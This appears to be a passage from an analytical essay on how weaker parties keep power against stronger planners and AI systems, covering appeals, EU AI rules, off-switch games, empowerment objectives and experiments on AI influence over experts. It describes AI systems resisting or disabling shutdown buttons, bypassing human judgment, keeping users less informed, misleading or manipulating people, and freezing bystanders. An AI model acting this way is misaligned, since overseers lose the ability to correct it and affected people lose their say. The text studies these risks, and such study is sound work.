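### Withdrawing after saying yes

The farmers may agree to 60 per cent and find out three years later that it was a mistake. A right to withdraw lets them refuse at that point, but their fallback may have changed.

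Suppose that each season at the higher level makes going back to 20 per cent another 3 points worse for the farmers, because they sell their old pumps and plant thirstier crops. If the authority can make a new offer each season, the level the farmers will accept rises from 60 to 75 after five seasons. They have then lost most of the value of their veto without agreeing to give any of it up. To keep that value, they would have to maintain the pumps and keep some land in the old crops, which costs money every year. The authority should pay part of that, since the option to go back made it safe for the farmers to agree.

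Some decisions can't be reversed. A patient can withdraw consent to an operation the night before, but hardly halfway through. Ji adds that a big choice can change the person who makes it, so that they later judge the result by different values. People who have lived with a decision for ten years may be content because they have adapted, so their contentment is weak evidence that they would have chosen it beforehand.

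A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. The authority then has to persuade the farmers to renew, whereas an ordinary right to withdraw requires the farmers to organise themselves and act. The clause works only if the river returns to 20 per cent on that date. If the old terms continued during negotiations, the authority could prolong them by delaying the talks.

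Legislatures often renew laws that have sunset clauses. The United States Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until March 2020, when it failed to agree on another extension and they lapsed, almost two decades after the Act passed.

If the term is too short, hold-up returns. Suppose a canal costs the authority 60 points and gains it 10 a season, and the authority values each season at 0.9 times the one before. It needs nine seasons to recover the cost, so it won't build the canal under a five-season agreement. The farmers could agree to nine seasons, or to five with a promise to pay part of the remaining cost if they leave. The two sides should fix that payment at the start, because an authority that could set it later could make it too high for the farmers to leave.

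### Appeals that few people make

When someone else has already made a decision, the weaker party can refuse it by appealing. Appeals succeed at a very high rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent.

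Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials (roughly 470,000), and 80.7 per cent of the appeals (roughly 380,000) succeeded at least in part. About 91 per cent of the denials therefore stood, almost all of them because nobody appealed.

Fewer than four-fifths of the other denials may have been wrong, since people probably appeal their strongest cases, and KFF notes that some requests may have failed at first only because a document was missing. But if people had appealed the other denials too and succeeded even half as often, the insurers would have approved about 1.5 million more requests, in full or in part.

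The low appeal rate may be partly due to patients' expectations. Suppose a patient values a treatment at $1,000 and would pay $200 to avoid the time and worry of an appeal. Appealing makes sense if they think the chance of success is above 20 per cent. A patient who assumes that insurers rarely change their minds will give up, but would probably appeal if they knew the real success rate. Printing that rate on the denial letter would be a cheap way to find out how much this matters.

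Ill patients may also be unable to wait. An appeal that succeeds after a month is little help to someone who needed rehabilitation that week. But illness alone can't explain appeal rates, because they vary between companies, from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS Health.

The first appeal goes to the insurer that issued the denial, so the stronger party reviews its own decision. Even so, insurers reverse themselves most of the time. One possible reason is that a denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Another is that so few people appeal that granting most appeals costs insurers little. Because most people don't appeal, an insurer that denied a request by mistake would still avoid paying about nine times out of ten.

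The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of how satisfied people are with decisions, and the success rate doesn't reliably show how well they are protected. An appeal system can protect more patients if it doesn't depend on each of them acting. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, and require the insurer to reopen similar cases if the sample shows a pattern of mistakes.

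### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a bank's automatic refusal of a loan.

The right has large exceptions. A company can automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Someone who needs the loan may have little choice about consenting.

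Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It may not apply if an employee looks at each case before confirming the computer's answer, although an employee who confirms nearly everything adds little to the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

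The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. (Whether a capable system would accept being stopped is a separate problem.)

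Article 14 gives these powers to people who work for the organisation using the system. Ji likewise criticises research on human control of AI for focusing mostly on the professional operating a system and less on the person it is used to judge. Giving an official at the water authority a stop button helps the farmers only if they can get the official to press it.

Article 86 lets people ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't entitle them to a different decision, so they need some other right to make use of what they learn. It also excludes systems used as safety components in supplying water, gas or electricity. If the authority's planning system were one of these, it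 would count as high-risk, but the farmers would have no right to an explanation under this article.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force a few days earlier and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to keep its original date. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk appear to have been postponed too. People may therefore struggle to rely on that right before December 2027.

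### Algorithmic recourse and its limits

An explanation of why a system refused someone may not show them what to do next. Algorithmic recourse tries to find a change the person could make that would reverse the refusal. For a person with characteristics *x*, it looks for characteristics *x*′ that the system would accept and picks those that are easiest to reach from *x*.

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for each thousand pounds of income and 5 for each year in their current job, subtracts 3 for each thousand pounds of debt, and requires a score of 100. An applicant who earns £40,000, has been in her job for three years and owes £5,000 scores 80 + 15 − 15 = 80. She could reach 100 by earning £10,000 more, or by paying off the debt and staying in her job for another year.

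The first suggestion could easily fail. If she gets the raise by changing employers, her years in the job go back to zero, and she scores only 85. A method that treats each characteristic as independent misses this, so later methods, which Ji reviews, are designed to suggest changes that a person can make and to account for the other effects of those changes.

She may also spend a year following the lender's advice, which was correct when she got it, and find that the lender has since raised the pass mark to 105. A lender could solve this by promising in writing to approve her if she meets the stated conditions within two years. Without such a promise, the lender bears none of the risk that its advice will turn out to be useless, and that risk falls most heavily on those least able to recover from a wasted year.

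Sometimes a person who is refused has no recourse. If her score depended only on her age or where she grew up, she could do nothing to change it. A search for changes that would reverse the refusal would find none, but that result would at least give her grounds to ask why those factors count.

Ji mainly objects that recourse usually starts after someone else has set the target. The applicant learns how to satisfy the lender's formula, but the formula stays the same even if it is wrong. An appeal can challenge the formula. Suppose the authority's system rejects the farmers' plan for 40 per cent and reports that it would accept the same plan at 55. That is useful to know, and the farmers might even accept 55. But if the system rejected 40 because it left dry wells out of its costs, they need a body that can order the authority to include them and rerun the comparison.

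## Giving the stronger party reasons to respect others' power

Suppose a court orders the authority to divert no more than 40 per cent of the river at the main gate. The authority's planning system could comply but recommend pumping the rest from boreholes beside the river, which would lower the farmers' wells just as much. The farmers could ask the court to add boreholes to the order, but the system can find new gaps faster than the farmers can close them. Even a well-enforced right to refuse has this weakness when the party it binds plans better than the people who wrote it.

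The farmers could rely less on rules if the system had its own reasons to leave them able to choose. While a court can't give a water board new motives, developers can choose what they train an AI system to pursue, although training doesn't always produce what they intended. They could make the system depend on people's judgment to find out what is good for those people, or they could make its goal people's ability to choose.

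### The off-switch game

Most goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve them afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether this action is.

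Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the human to decide and she always judges correctly, she stops every bad action, and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule requiring it.

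The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose something if the human might stop it by mistake. The human's choice must also be informative. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

### Less capable judges

Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

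0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls below 2 once *e* passes 40 per cent, after which the robot does better by acting without her. The judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time, so this robot wouldn't wait for them.

If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, it gains by waiting for the human only when the human's error rate, *e*, is below 1 − *p*. The robot's own error rate would be 1 − *p* if it always acted.

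| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A system that knows more will often be more confident, and a less capable judge makes more mistakes. Both weaken the system's reason to defer, so that reason may disappear when the gap in capability is largest. The game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks. When the robot is 95 per cent confident, even a perfect judge adds only half a point, so the robot would act alone if waiting for her lost more than that.

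Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some judges shouldn't have an off switch, such as an unaccompanied toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car. Few people would object to that, but the farmers have more to worry about, because the system itself estimates how often they err, and they lose their say if its estimate is too high.

It also matters when people err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors unrealistic, and works out what the robot would choose given any beliefs and any pattern of errors. The farmers may err most about effects over decades, where they have the most to lose. They would probably err less if the system asked them only how much those effects matter to them.

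All this applies only to a system that aims to do what is best for the farmers. If the authority has trained the system only to supply the towns, being unsure what the farmers want gives it no reason to defer to them.

### Private information

A helpful system may also bypass a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which operating system version she has, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

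| User's version | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. They do better this way because legacy code can do little harm, and the user stops modern code on the computers it would crash.

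A better-informed user can end up making fewer of the decisions. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits for a user who knows only the first digit of her version. If she knows the whole number, the best joint plan has the assistant run one of the two kinds of code without asking. Extra information never makes the best joint plan worse, and here the user gains from it, as the average rises from 1 to 4/3.

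If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, she could make every decision without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that when it can tell her only part of what it knows, allowing one more message can turn an assistant that always waits for her decision into one that almost never does. Less capable people are usually in this position because they can take in only part of what the system knows. If the user also ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to wait, giving her more information can make the result worse, so a helpful assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed.

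These games count only the results of the action and give no value to the human's having a say.

### Empowerment as a goal

Some researchers have instead tried to make a person's power to affect the world the thing a system pursues. Their usual measure comes from information theory, where a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the world as a channel, with a person's actions as the message sent and the resulting state of the world as the message received. They called its capacity empowerment:

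empowerment = the maximum of *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where *A* is the person's actions, *S* is the state that follows and *H* is uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When actions have certain results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. A farmer whose sluice has eight settings, each giving a different water level, has 3 bits. If the authority keeps the level constant whatever she does, she has none, though she can still turn the wheel.

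*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to build assistants that help people without guessing what they want. In one simulation, four heavy blocks surrounded a person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go.

| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
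| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guessed among all possible goals | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Guessing worked best when the assistant had a short list of goals that included the right one. Otherwise, it sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted and then waited for another clue that never came.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a spacecraft in a game with an AI copilot. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that earned a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The bonus was based on how widely the craft's possible future positions were spread, a quick substitute for empowerment. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which shows that putting too much weight on keeping people's options open can stop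 them from using any of those options.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Channel capacity doesn't distinguish between goals people could reach and states they might end up in by chance, and it doesn't account for their mistakes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure that addresses both problems and covers a whole population.

For each person and each possible goal, the system estimates a capability *C* between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced according to how long that would take. A goal is any condition the world could satisfy, such as the lower well holding water in August. The system doesn't try to learn which goals people have, but it needs a model of how they would behave if they had a given goal, including their mistakes, their expectations of others and the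 social norms they follow.

The system then combines one person's capabilities into an effective number of options:

*X* = *C*₁² + *C*₂² + *C*₃² + …

The person's power is log₂ *X*, in bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Two certain goals give an *X* of 2, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give only 1.

To combine people, the system adds up the inverse of each person's *X*, which gives a score for the group's lack of power:

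*D* = 1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + …

Two farmers with four options each have a *D* of 0.5. If one had sixteen options and the other had one, *D* would be 1.06, although their combined total would still be four bits. The system prefers the equal split because its *D* is lower.

Finally, the system adds up *D* over time, giving later periods less weight, and averages over the possible futures:

long-term power = −log₂ of the average of (*D*₀ + *γD*₁ + *γ*²*D*₂ + …),

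where *γ* is between 0 and 1. The full formula has four adjustable exponents. In the version above, the first is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, and the rest are 1 for simplicity.

| Exponent | What it applies to | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| ζ | Each capability *C* | Reliable goals count for more |
| ξ | Each person's *X* | People with the least power get more protection |
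| η | Each period's *D* | Good periods make up less for bad ones |
| ρ | The total for each possible future | The system avoids uncertain futures more |

The system usually picks actions that score well, but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and maximizing an incomplete measure could do great damage to whatever it leaves out.

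The right value of ξ depends on how many people there are. With ξ at 1, the system can't justify cutting one farmer from two options to one by helping one other farmer who also has two. But it could justify the cut by raising two other farmers from two options to five each, since *D* would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. To rule out such trades among 50 farmers with two options each, ξ would have to be at least 5.65.

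### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the system's behaviour in several simple situations. A system that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as it could. Theirs offers fewer to people who make more mistakes, because a long menu makes it harder to pick the right item. With ζ at 2, their formula gives these menus:

| Chance of picking the option they want from two | Number of options offered |
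|---|---|
| 73% | 2 |
| 88% | 6 |
| 95% | 19 |

Their system also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and loses 1 per cent of a goal's value with each step of delay, the system does best by asking once before it obeys. This raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would lower it slightly, because the person might fail to confirm a correct order.

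The system would make binding commitments too, since people can plan better if they know how it will respond. In the valley, it might commit to a diversion level for each possible result of the farmers' vote.

The only experiment so far is small. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) used an earlier version of the measure to train a simulated robot in a grid where a locked door blocked a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, even though it didn't know the person's goal. This shows that the measure can produce useful help in a small grid with one person. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

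### Which options count

The measure can count only conditions represented in the system's model of the world. If the authority's model records gate settings in detail but leaves out groundwater, the farmers' ability to keep their wells full adds nothing to their score. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model or set of goals could lead to wishful thinking. Whoever builds the model has a form of agenda control, so the farmers should help decide what goes into it.

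Less capable participants also need a say in how the system models their limits. If the system estimates that they pick correctly between two options 73 per cent of the time when the true figure is 95, it will offer them two plans instead of nineteen. They may never get the chance to show they could have handled more.

Counting every goal equally, whether or not anyone wants it, creates another problem. Suppose the farmers can choose a diversion of either 20 or 40 per cent, so that *X* is 2. The system then fixes the level at 20 but lets them paint the canal in any of four colours. If each distinct outcome counts as a goal, *X* rises to 4 and their measured power doubles from 1 bit to 2, even though they have lost the only option they cared about.

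Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could give more weight to goals it believes people have. This would deal with the paint, but the system would have to guess what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

### Conflicts between people

Helping one person can take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 grids. The assistant worked only for the user. The researchers checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

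This happened in 27 to 56 per cent of grids when the assistant's goal was the user's empowerment, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, the range was 49 to 96 per cent. The 96 per cent came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, and they often did so when the bystander moved near the user. In another case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. An assistant working for the upper farms could ignore the lower wells in the same way.

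Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that added the two people's empowerment together. In 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did significantly worse at reaching goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes everyone, but somebody still has to choose the exponents that set how much one person may lose for others to gain.

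### Manipulation

Heitzig and Potham measure what people could achieve if they wanted it, so changing what people want may not change the score. The system could persuade the farmers to want 80 per cent without changing their ability to get 40, so they would keep that power but never use it. Giving more weight to people's actual goals could make this worse, because the system could then raise the score by persuading people to want whatever they can already get.

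The system might also mislead people about each other. Suppose each farmer will save water only if the others do. The system could keep the wells full and everyone's options open by telling each farmer that all the others are saving. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this risk and suggest penalising the system when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own.

People's measured power can also rise while the gap between them and the system widens. If the system shares all its research findings but people can't understand most of them, people gain a little power and the system gains much more.

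### Corrigibility

A corrigible system lets people modify it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to make a system with a given goal corrigible without otherwise changing what it does. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares's group found was a system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Indifference to shutdown is hard to improve on. Suppose a system expects 10 points from carrying on, and its developers give it a bonus for shutting down. With a bonus of 9, it has a reason to disable its off switch, and with a bonus of 11, it has a reason to press the switch itself. At exactly 10, it has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to repair a broken switch.

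Heitzig and Potham describe their system as corrigible because it asks for confirmation and hesitates before irreversible changes, but their analysis also shows limits to this. In most cases, the system would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would leave a pause button working unless it expected people to press either button too often or to lose too much without its help.

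They add that it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since the system would resist only when doing so increased human power by their measure. But people may want to destroy the system because the measure is wrong, in which case a high score on it is no reason to keep the system running.

Corrigibility protects whoever controls the switch. If the authority controls it, a perfectly corrigible system can divert 80 per cent until the authority tells it to stop, and the farmers have no more say than before. Heitzig and Potham's objective takes account of the farmers whether or not they have a switch, but it lets the system overrule them on its own shutdown.

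The farmers could ask for both a system that aims to preserve their options and a switch in the village hall that cuts the power to its gate motors. The switch would be another rule that a more capable party might find a way around, but the farmers can test this one by pulling the lever and seeing whether the gates stop.

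## Measuring whether the weaker party has influence

The farmers can find out whether a switch works by pulling it, but it is harder for them to find out whether their views affect how much of the river the authority takes. If they want 40 per cent and the authority settles on 45, they can't tell from that decision alone whether it listened to them or whether its engineers found that the canal leaks above 45.

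An experiment can get round this by changing one thing at random, many times over, and comparing the average results.

| What the experimenter varies | What the results show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The preference that the weaker party states | How far the decision responds to it | Whether the preference was informed |
| The option that an adviser favours | How far the adviser determines the choice | Whether the advice was good |
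| Whether a recommendation contains a planted error | How often people catch errors of that kind | How often real errors occur |
| Whether the weaker party has a particular right or helper | What that right or helper is worth | Why it helps |

The eviction trials in Massachusetts varied the help tenants got. Averages from such comparisons can hide the fact that some people end up worse off. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid.

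### Varying what the farmers say they want

Varying the stated preference comes closest to the definition of influence. Before the real consultation, an auditor could run the authority's planning system through 100 practice ones, telling it in half of them that the farmers want 30 per cent and in the other half that they want 50. Suppose the system proposes an average of 62 per cent when told 30, and 66 when told 50. The proposal has moved 4 points for a 20-point change in preference, so the farmers' influence is 0.2.

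That estimate is still very rough. If the proposals within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/50), or 2 points. The farmers' influence could then plausibly be anything from 0 to 0.4. With 400 runs, the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.3. An auditor can repeat the consultation 400 times with software, but not with a committee of officials. Even the software may behave differently if it can tell that the consultation isn't real.

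A high influence score doesn't always mean the farmers are doing well. Under the take-it-or-leave-it offer, their influence was 2 but they gained nothing, so the auditor should also report their loss.

The score would also be high if the authority had talked the farmers into the preference it then satisfied. To detect this, an experimenter has to vary what the farmers' adviser recommends.

### An AI agent with a random lean

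*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of this kind. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) worked with the software agent Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend or end an advisory programme for its members. The trial tested the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

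The analysis involved four choices that had no single right answer. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, with instructions not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

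The table combines the options in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) with the results for each choice in Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield for each unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | 90% |
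| How to compare results | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, analysts matched the agent 86 per cent of the time, but they would have matched it about half the time even if they had ignored it. A better measure is how much the agent's lean changed the chance that an analyst chose an option. About 86 per cent of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when the agent favoured the other one, a difference of 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flips that set the agent's lean determined about 72 per cent of the choices. In the other 28 per cent, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured.

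Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for one. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent opposed their view and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. So the agent influenced people who already had an opinion, not just those without one.

### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent also had a random lean on the final recommendation, but this lean had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. The estimated effect is 17 points in the main statistical model, which adjusts for differences between the analysts, with a p-value of 0.069. Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.037. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that both values come from one-tailed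 tests, which check for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double them, and neither would then be statistically significant.

By that stage the analysts had their own results, and a rule of thumb that the programme should raise productivity by 3 to 4 per cent. Both limited what the agent could argue. But the agent had already influenced what those results measured. Using only the agent's leans on the four earlier choices, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, and four coin flips have 16 possible combinations spread over only 50 people, so the 82 per cent may not hold up in another trial.

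If it does hold up, the agent could largely determine a recommendation without arguing for it. In the valley, a system that persuaded the farmers to count crop yields and leave out well levels might never have to mention 80 per cent, because the farmers would calculate that figure themselves.

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. That seems right for a single analyst. But most of the analysts who heard an equally honest argument for the opposite option accepted that one, so the analysts' choices depended on which argument they happened to hear. That is a loss for an analyst whose recommendation depends on which option wins, though not for someone who really doesn't care.

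The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers made the leans strong so that they could measure them, and they studied one task in one field with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent's everyday preferences are probably weaker, but they aren't random, so research teams that use the same model might all lean the same way.

The agent may also have been useful. Eleven other analysts chose to work without it. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it, and six of the eleven made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. But those eleven had less experience on average and were not randomly assigned to their group, so the agent may not explain the differences.

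The researchers suggest having agents argue for both options and asking experts for their view before the agent gives its own. Turner proposes that the assistant state each choice explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Another trial could assign these safeguards at random and measure how much they reduce the 72 points.

### What people report about their own choices

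Influence is hard to measure by asking people about it afterwards. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately but were less accurate about where those decisions came from. In their written justifications, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Of those who answered the final survey, 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who said it had led.

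People made similar mistakes long before AI agents. According to The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices, and the estate agents' valuations shifted towards those prices as much as undergraduates' did. The undergraduates admitted that the listed prices had affected them, while the estate agents largely denied it and pointed to the neighbourhood or the property's features.

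Satisfaction is no better a guide, since people in Anthropic's Project Deal rated deals made by the weaker agent about as fair as those made by the stronger one. An auditor would learn more by comparing the farmers' later votes with what they wrote down before talking to any adviser, though this can't show whether farmers who changed their minds were misled or learned something.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

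Experimenters can better distinguish learning from being misled by giving people bad advice on questions with known answers. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro reported five such experiments in July 2026, with 3,132 participants in total. People answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. The AI suggestions were deliberately wrong.

According to TecnoAndroid's summary of the results, people who saw a suggestion were far less likely to say they didn't know. They answered more questions, but their accuracy fell to about a third of what people managed without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

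These experiments measure how vulnerable people are to bad advice, not whether AI advice does harm overall. If people answered 30 per cent of questions correctly alone, 10 per cent after a wrong suggestion and 90 per cent after a right one, they would do better with the AI as long as more than a quarter of its suggestions were right. Good systems easily exceed that on many kinds of question.

The drop in "I don't know" answers may matter more than the drop in accuracy. A farmer who realises she can't judge a claim about groundwater has a reason to call in a hydrologist or ask for a trial. If a fluent suggestion removes her doubt, she may not do either, even though she still has the right to.

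### What an override rate hides

Organisations often count how many of an AI system's recommendations people reject, because the figure is easy to collect. A low rate can mean that the advice is good or that people have stopped checking it. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that people reject, and *r* the share of good ones that they reject. Then

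override rate = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*r*.

Very different situations can produce the same rate.

| Situation | Recommendations that are wrong (*w*) | Wrong ones rejected (*c*) | Good ones rejected (*r*) | Override rate | Wrong ones accepted, as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser, alert user | 5% | 80% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Poor adviser, inattentive user | 30% | 15% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
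| User who rejects at random | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 19% |

An organisation could set a minimum override rate, but that would make things worse. Users could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

Planted errors give an estimate of *c*. Airports test luggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to some X-rays. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, which is an estimate of this kind. To estimate *w*, independent experts can review a random sample of recommendations without knowing which ones the users rejected.

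A planted-error test needs many errors, because a user who catches 16 out of 20 could have a true detection rate between about 56 and 94 per cent. The errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and people who know about the test may pay more attention while it lasts. In the valley, the neutral hydrologist could put a few false well levels into practice reports and remove them before anyone acted on them.

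The trend in the override rate can be just as misleading. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code are less likely to give the agent full latitude. Suppose new users reject 10 per cent of requests and experienced users reject 4 per cent. If a growing product always has equal numbers of each, the overall rate stays at 7 per cent, even though each user rejects a smaller share of requests as they gain experience. To detect this, the auditor has to follow the same people over time.

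Counting rejections also gives every decision equal weight. Claude Code's median stretch of uninterrupted work has stayed at around 45 seconds, but stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who reviews only the result of 45 minutes of work has many more choices to check at once.

People may also have to complete less work to have time to check it. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they completed less of the test. The study can't establish that delegating caused the mistakes, because it was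 small and participants chose how much to delegate. But it does suggest that an employer who measures only completed work will reward people for not checking.

### Scoring AI assistants

HumanAgencyBench tests AI assistants for six kinds of behaviour that Sturgeon and colleagues think support human agency.

| Dimension | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information that the task depends on |
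| Avoid value manipulation | Doesn't try to change the values that the user has expressed |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves major choices to the user |
| Encourage learning | Helps a user who wants to learn to work out the answer |
| Maintain social boundaries | Doesn't present itself as a friend or partner |

Language models wrote and screened the users' messages, and a language model scored each assistant's replies against a rubric. This makes the test easy to repeat and extend. But if the models share a weakness, the test could have a flaw that the scoring doesn't reveal.

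AI assistants in 2025 gave low to moderate support for agency, which varied a good deal between developers. More capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models had the highest support overall but the lowest score on avoiding value manipulation, so the overall score can be misleading. An assistant that scored 90 on five dimensions and 0 on avoiding manipulation would average 75, ranking above one that scored 70 on all six. Farmers negotiating with the assistant's owner might well prefer the one that scored 70.

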